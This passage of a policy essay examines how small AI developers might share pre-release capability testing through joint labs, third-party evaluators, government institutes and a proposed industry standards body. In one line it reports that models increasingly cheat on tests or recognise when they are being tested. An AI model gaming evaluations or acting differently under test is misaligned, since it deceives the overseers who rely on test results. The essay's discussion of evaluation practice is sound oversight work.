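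The case shows that a small developer can delay an open-weight release and use the time to learn. OpenAI worked with outside researchers between stages and reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay doesn't seem to have put off investors, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, halfway through the staged release.

Delaying GPT-2 did OpenAI little harm because it had no customers to lose. OpenAI also hadn't said in advance what evidence would stop the next stage of the release, so it judged each stage without the fixed threshold that a capability gate has. The lack of misuse is hard to interpret because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

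OpenAI also couldn't control how long the delay remained useful. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. By the time OpenAI released the original, the copy had been available to download for more than two months.

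## Whether outside bodies can supply what smaller organisations lack

A small organisation today could ask outsiders for much more help than OpenAI sought during the staged release of GPT-2. The fourth view of the capability gate is that small organisations should share one instead of each building their own, because tests, experts and independence cost each organisation less when many share the cost.

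If twenty companies like the thirty-person one each spent $400,000 a year on testing, they would spend $8 million in total. A joint laboratory with ten engineers at $200,000 each and 200 days of expert time at $1,500 a day would cost them $2.3 million. Computing would add $380,000, because every model still has to go through the tests. Each company's share would be $134,000, or $184,000 if it also lent the laboratory a quarter of an engineer's time to help with elicitation. Either way, it would save more than half. These figures are invented, and they assume that the engineers can reuse most of their set-up from one model to the next.

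The laboratory might also test better than a company could. With 80 releases a year to test, its staff would learn what an ordinary score looks like and notice an odd one, which is hard for a company that tests only four. They could keep a set of questions that developers had not seen and apply a threshold that a company's founder could not raise the week before a launch. Careful testing would not put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went through the same tests, unless its model failed and theirs passed.

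### What organisations can share

Test software is the easiest thing to share because copies are free. Test questions are harder to share because they will eventually end up in training data if every developer can read them, so an outside body has to keep the best ones private. Biologists and security experts can work for several clients. An outside body can also give an independent verdict on a model, which a small firm can't do because its testers work for the founder.

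The firm still decides whether to stop, unless it signs a contract that gives someone else a veto. Frontier labs have kept this power too. OpenAI's new guidelines for training runs, as thezvi summarises them, call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for OpenAI.

Firms that agreed among themselves when to release would also take a legal risk, since consumers have already sued four large developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. It is safer for the shared body to report results and for each firm to decide alone when to release.

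Each firm also bears its own lost revenue. The members could pay into a fund that compensates anyone whose model fails, but this would give a firm with a disappointing new model a reason to fail the tests. The fund would also need about $2.1 million to cover salaries at just three of the twenty companies during six-week pauses, which is nearly the cost of the whole laboratory.

### Free tests that anyone can run

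Part of such a laboratory already exists. Abbas and colleagues maintain Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests for Inspect, AISI's testing software. AISI paid for the collection's development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy funded the coordination of volunteers. One of the collection's three intended audiences is technical teams that test their own models against industry benchmarks, a description that fits a small developer well.

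The tests fall into nine categories, including coding, cybersecurity and safeguards, but biology has no category of its own. The maintainers run models without elicitation to keep comparisons consistent. A developer could therefore use the scores to compare models, but would need a separate, properly elicited test to judge how dangerous a model is.

Volunteers who add a test often check it on a random sample, capped at $100 or at 10–20% of the questions, which can miss rare errors. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn that if hundreds of small developers used the same faulty test, they would all make the same mistake.

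They also want a trusted database of past results, because organisations waste computing power repeating one another's tests. A small developer could gain more from it than the money saved on a few runs. If the database held every model's individual answers, the developer could compare its own model with a stronger one question by question.

Free tests can be inadequate for a specialised model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that Cisco, the networking company, had written its own benchmark for its open-source security models because it had no better way to measure them. Cisco can afford to do that, but a start-up with an equally specialised model would probably have to use a poor test or find a partner.

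### Specialist evaluators and the AEF-1 standard

A developer that needs more than software can approach a specialist evaluator such as SecureBio or METR. Frontier labs use such evaluators to confirm their own results, add independence and fill gaps in expertise, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). These evaluators complement the labs' internal testing teams, but a small developer may want them to replace such a team, which is a larger job.

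METR helped G42, an organisation behind the frontier, write its framework, but helping with a policy is different from testing a model. SecureBio's published principles name two recent assessments, both of OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), but do not exclude smaller clients. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments, so a small firm's budget need not rule one out.

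SecureBio also follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The current version dates from December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's minimum conditions. Evaluators need at least the freedom to ask the model any question, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

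The table shows how SecureBio applies the standard. The last column is an inference about what a small developer would have to accept.

| Subject | SecureBio's practice | What a small developer would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tests a version close to the planned release, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training | Handing over both versions before launch |
| Resources | States publicly if its access was insufficient | A release date that leaves time for the tests |
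| Money | Discloses any funding, and never lets it depend on the results | Paying any agreed fee even if the model does badly |
| Independence | Chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis | A conclusion that the developer may dislike |
| Publication | Discloses its tests, settings and results, except for hazardous or confidential details | No right to remove unfavourable findings |

An open-weight developer can easily meet the access condition because it already plans to release the weights publicly. Giving an outside body enough time is harder for a firm that is running out of cash.

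SecureBio also withholds part of each test from every outside organisation and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the rest. It gives developers only summary results, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. This is sensible, but it means the developer can't make the question-by-question comparison. The evaluator could make it instead, and report only the gap between the two models and the margin of error.

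AEF-1 covers only how evaluators work, so a small firm that wanted to be bound by their findings would have to write that into the contract.

Deployers have fewer established procedures to choose from. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing resources cover an evaluation from start to finish or come with evidence that they work in practice. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an effort called Appia, whose planned open specifications could help. It aims to let third parties check models and applications against common criteria and reuse the evidence. The camping company could then rely on a certificate for its supplier's model and pay an outsider to check only the refund tool.

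### When the tested firm pays

If a developer pays for its own assessment, the evaluator has a financial reason to please the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when people move between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

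Evaluators that charge nothing can still depend on the developer for access to its private models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that annoyed OpenAI could lose access to some of the most important models in the world.

Small clients have less power over an evaluator than large ones do, because an evaluator with 50 small clients loses little revenue if one leaves. But the clients might share what they know about evaluators and move to whichever one passes the most models, and a new evaluator could win business by passing more models than its competitors. A shared gate could avoid both problems if members paid a fixed yearly subscription and couldn't choose who tested their models.

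### What government institutes offer

AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, which removes the commercial conflict of interest. But the models they have tested from behind the frontier, such as Kimi K3, were among the most capable open-weight models in the world. An institute with limited staff has little reason to spend a week testing a model that gives attackers nothing beyond what they can already download.

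Published guidance may therefore be more useful to most small developers. In July 2026, institutes from ten governments issued advice for third-party evaluators in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). AISI expects such agreement between institutes to make different evaluations easier to compare, which would help a developer that wants to use another model's published results as evidence about its own model.

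Sharing tests doesn't give every participant equal control over them. Adan and colleagues examined the ten institutes' roles in three joint exercises between 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing new tests for fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran a model. There is no record that Canada ran one either, so national income doesn't fully explain the pattern. The records don't show whether either country wanted a different role.

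Control over a shared test matters for accuracy as well as fairness. In the exercise on AI agents, automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a company that built a Hindi model could get a wrong result. If no other member had Hindi speakers, the others probably wouldn't notice the error, so the company should be able to rerun the test and challenge the grading.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, which provide some direct evidence from small organisations. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained and tested its small language model InkubaLM on eight processors, using free Microsoft cloud credits. Lelapa designed its own tests, but Microsoft could have withdrawn the computing power.

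Only two of the twelve projects were highly independent, and both controlled their computing resources as well as the test design. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI had a foundation grant. The South African team behind SAfriSenti, a project on sentiment in local-language texts, had no outside funding and used its institutions' hardware and some rented computing. Independent testing can therefore be cheap if its scope is narrow, although SAfriSenti's reliance on volunteers limited its scale. These were language and speech benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about the cost of testing for biological weapons.

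All twelve projects relied on resources with an end date. A capability gate has the same weakness if it runs on donated credits. The developer might test its first model properly, lose the credits, and release the next one without testing it.

New shared facilities could reduce this dependence. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that a centre launched in October 2026 plans to support businesses and build a laboratory that tests AI against African languages and conditions. The centre may also certify systems once it has validated methods and qualified staff.

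### The planned standards authority

The largest proposal for a shared gate comes from the frontier labs. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

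*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body, SAFA, that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The labs modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and a federal agency supervises it. The labs haven't said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. Without powers like FINRA's, SAFA could publish a capability threshold but couldn't force companies to hold back models that crossed it.

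A small developer might still benefit from SAFA. According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would develop benchmarks to decide which models need an assessment. If it published its cut-offs and updated them every year, a thirty-person company could use them for free in place of METR's ageing reference scores. With a register of certified auditors, the company also wouldn't have to judge an auditor's competence itself.

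The plan has risks for the same companies. 李 reports that the organisers don't expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the body will make it harder for new competitors to enter, and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. Three companies that sell access to closed models might, in good faith, write rules that suit closed models. For instance, they might count account monitoring as an adequate safeguard, a rule that an open-weight developer could never comply with.

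The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources to run them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports similar doubts about CAISI's funding and expertise. It also notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, so even some large developers may not take part.

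### Embedded evaluators and the shortage of testers

Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators ongoing access, and Anthropic has already committed to doing so, according to a post quoted by ETV Bharat. An embedded evaluator could see whether staff dropped an awkward test or weakened a threshold, which is hard to tell from a finished report.

A thirty-person company couldn't justify a full-time evaluator and would rarely have enough work for one. Ten companies could share an evaluator who spends two days a month at each. However, the evaluator would learn the secrets of possible competitors, so the companies might prefer to share with firms in other fields. A part-time evaluator would also see much less than a permanent one, and a company could schedule awkward meetings for when the evaluator is away.

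These plans all need people with the same rare skills. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a frontier model before release. Several teams may have to share one connection to the model, with a usage limit. Models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Hard tests are also becoming expensive to write. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a benchmark in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that buying the details of a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million.

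Small developers compete with frontier labs for evaluators' time and will usually lose. Evaluators are often right to put the labs first, because the labs' models are more likely to be dangerous. New laws could increase demand for evaluators. Australia plans to require independent evaluation of frontier companies' models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

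Evaluators may also move away from pre-release testing, which smaller developers need most. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. This is a good argument for monitoring frontier labs earlier, but a weaker one for a small open-weight developer, whose model is less likely to cause harm by itself and whose only irreversible step is publishing the weights.

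The definition of a frontier developer affects who can join the queue for an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes any developer whose general-purpose system is up to a year behind the best, which would cover Z.ai and Moonshot. It recommends that all such developers have at least its lowest level of audit, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Even this audit could cost more than the thirty-person company's entire testing budget. A cheaper service might suit such a company better. An evaluator could spend three days reading the company's test transcripts and checking for poor elicitation, without running any tests itself.

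### Who could make a small gate binding

An outside verdict would have more force if someone with power over the firm required it. Large customers may have the most influence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models and on interviews with some developers. The interviews showed that developers give low priority to disclosing information such as data sources and costs unless doing so helps customers adopt the product or satisfies a legal requirement. The study didn't cover dangerous capabilities, but developers may well treat a biology test the same way.

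Customers will mostly ask about dangers to themselves. A bank buying a coding model wants to know whether the model leaks data or makes unauthorised changes, but has little commercial reason to pay for evidence that it can't help a stranger make a weapon. Pressure from private customers is therefore better suited to a deployer's gate on use. Governments have wider interests, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence.

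Insurers could charge more for an untested model or refuse to cover it, but they first have to decide whether to cover AI at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks and require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit AI cover. These recommendations would not apply directly to most small firms.

Insurance also works poorly for the worst harms. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the model causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe would add only $1,000 to the policy's expected cost, so the insurer will care more about frequent, moderate losses.

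Investors can act earlier than customers or insurers, because a start-up needs their money before it has a product. They could withhold part of an investment until the firm has a written threshold and a signed contract with an outside evaluator. This would be better than withholding it until the model passes a test, because that would give the founder another reason to want a pass. But an investor who gains from an early launch might waive the condition when a rival is about to release a model.

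Most small developers release their models through platforms that host open-weight models. These platforms could ask every developer to state which dangerous abilities it tested for, and hold back models in sensitive fields until an expert had read the answer. A determined developer could publish the weights elsewhere, so the requirement would mainly affect developers who had never thought about misuse, which in biology could be a large group.
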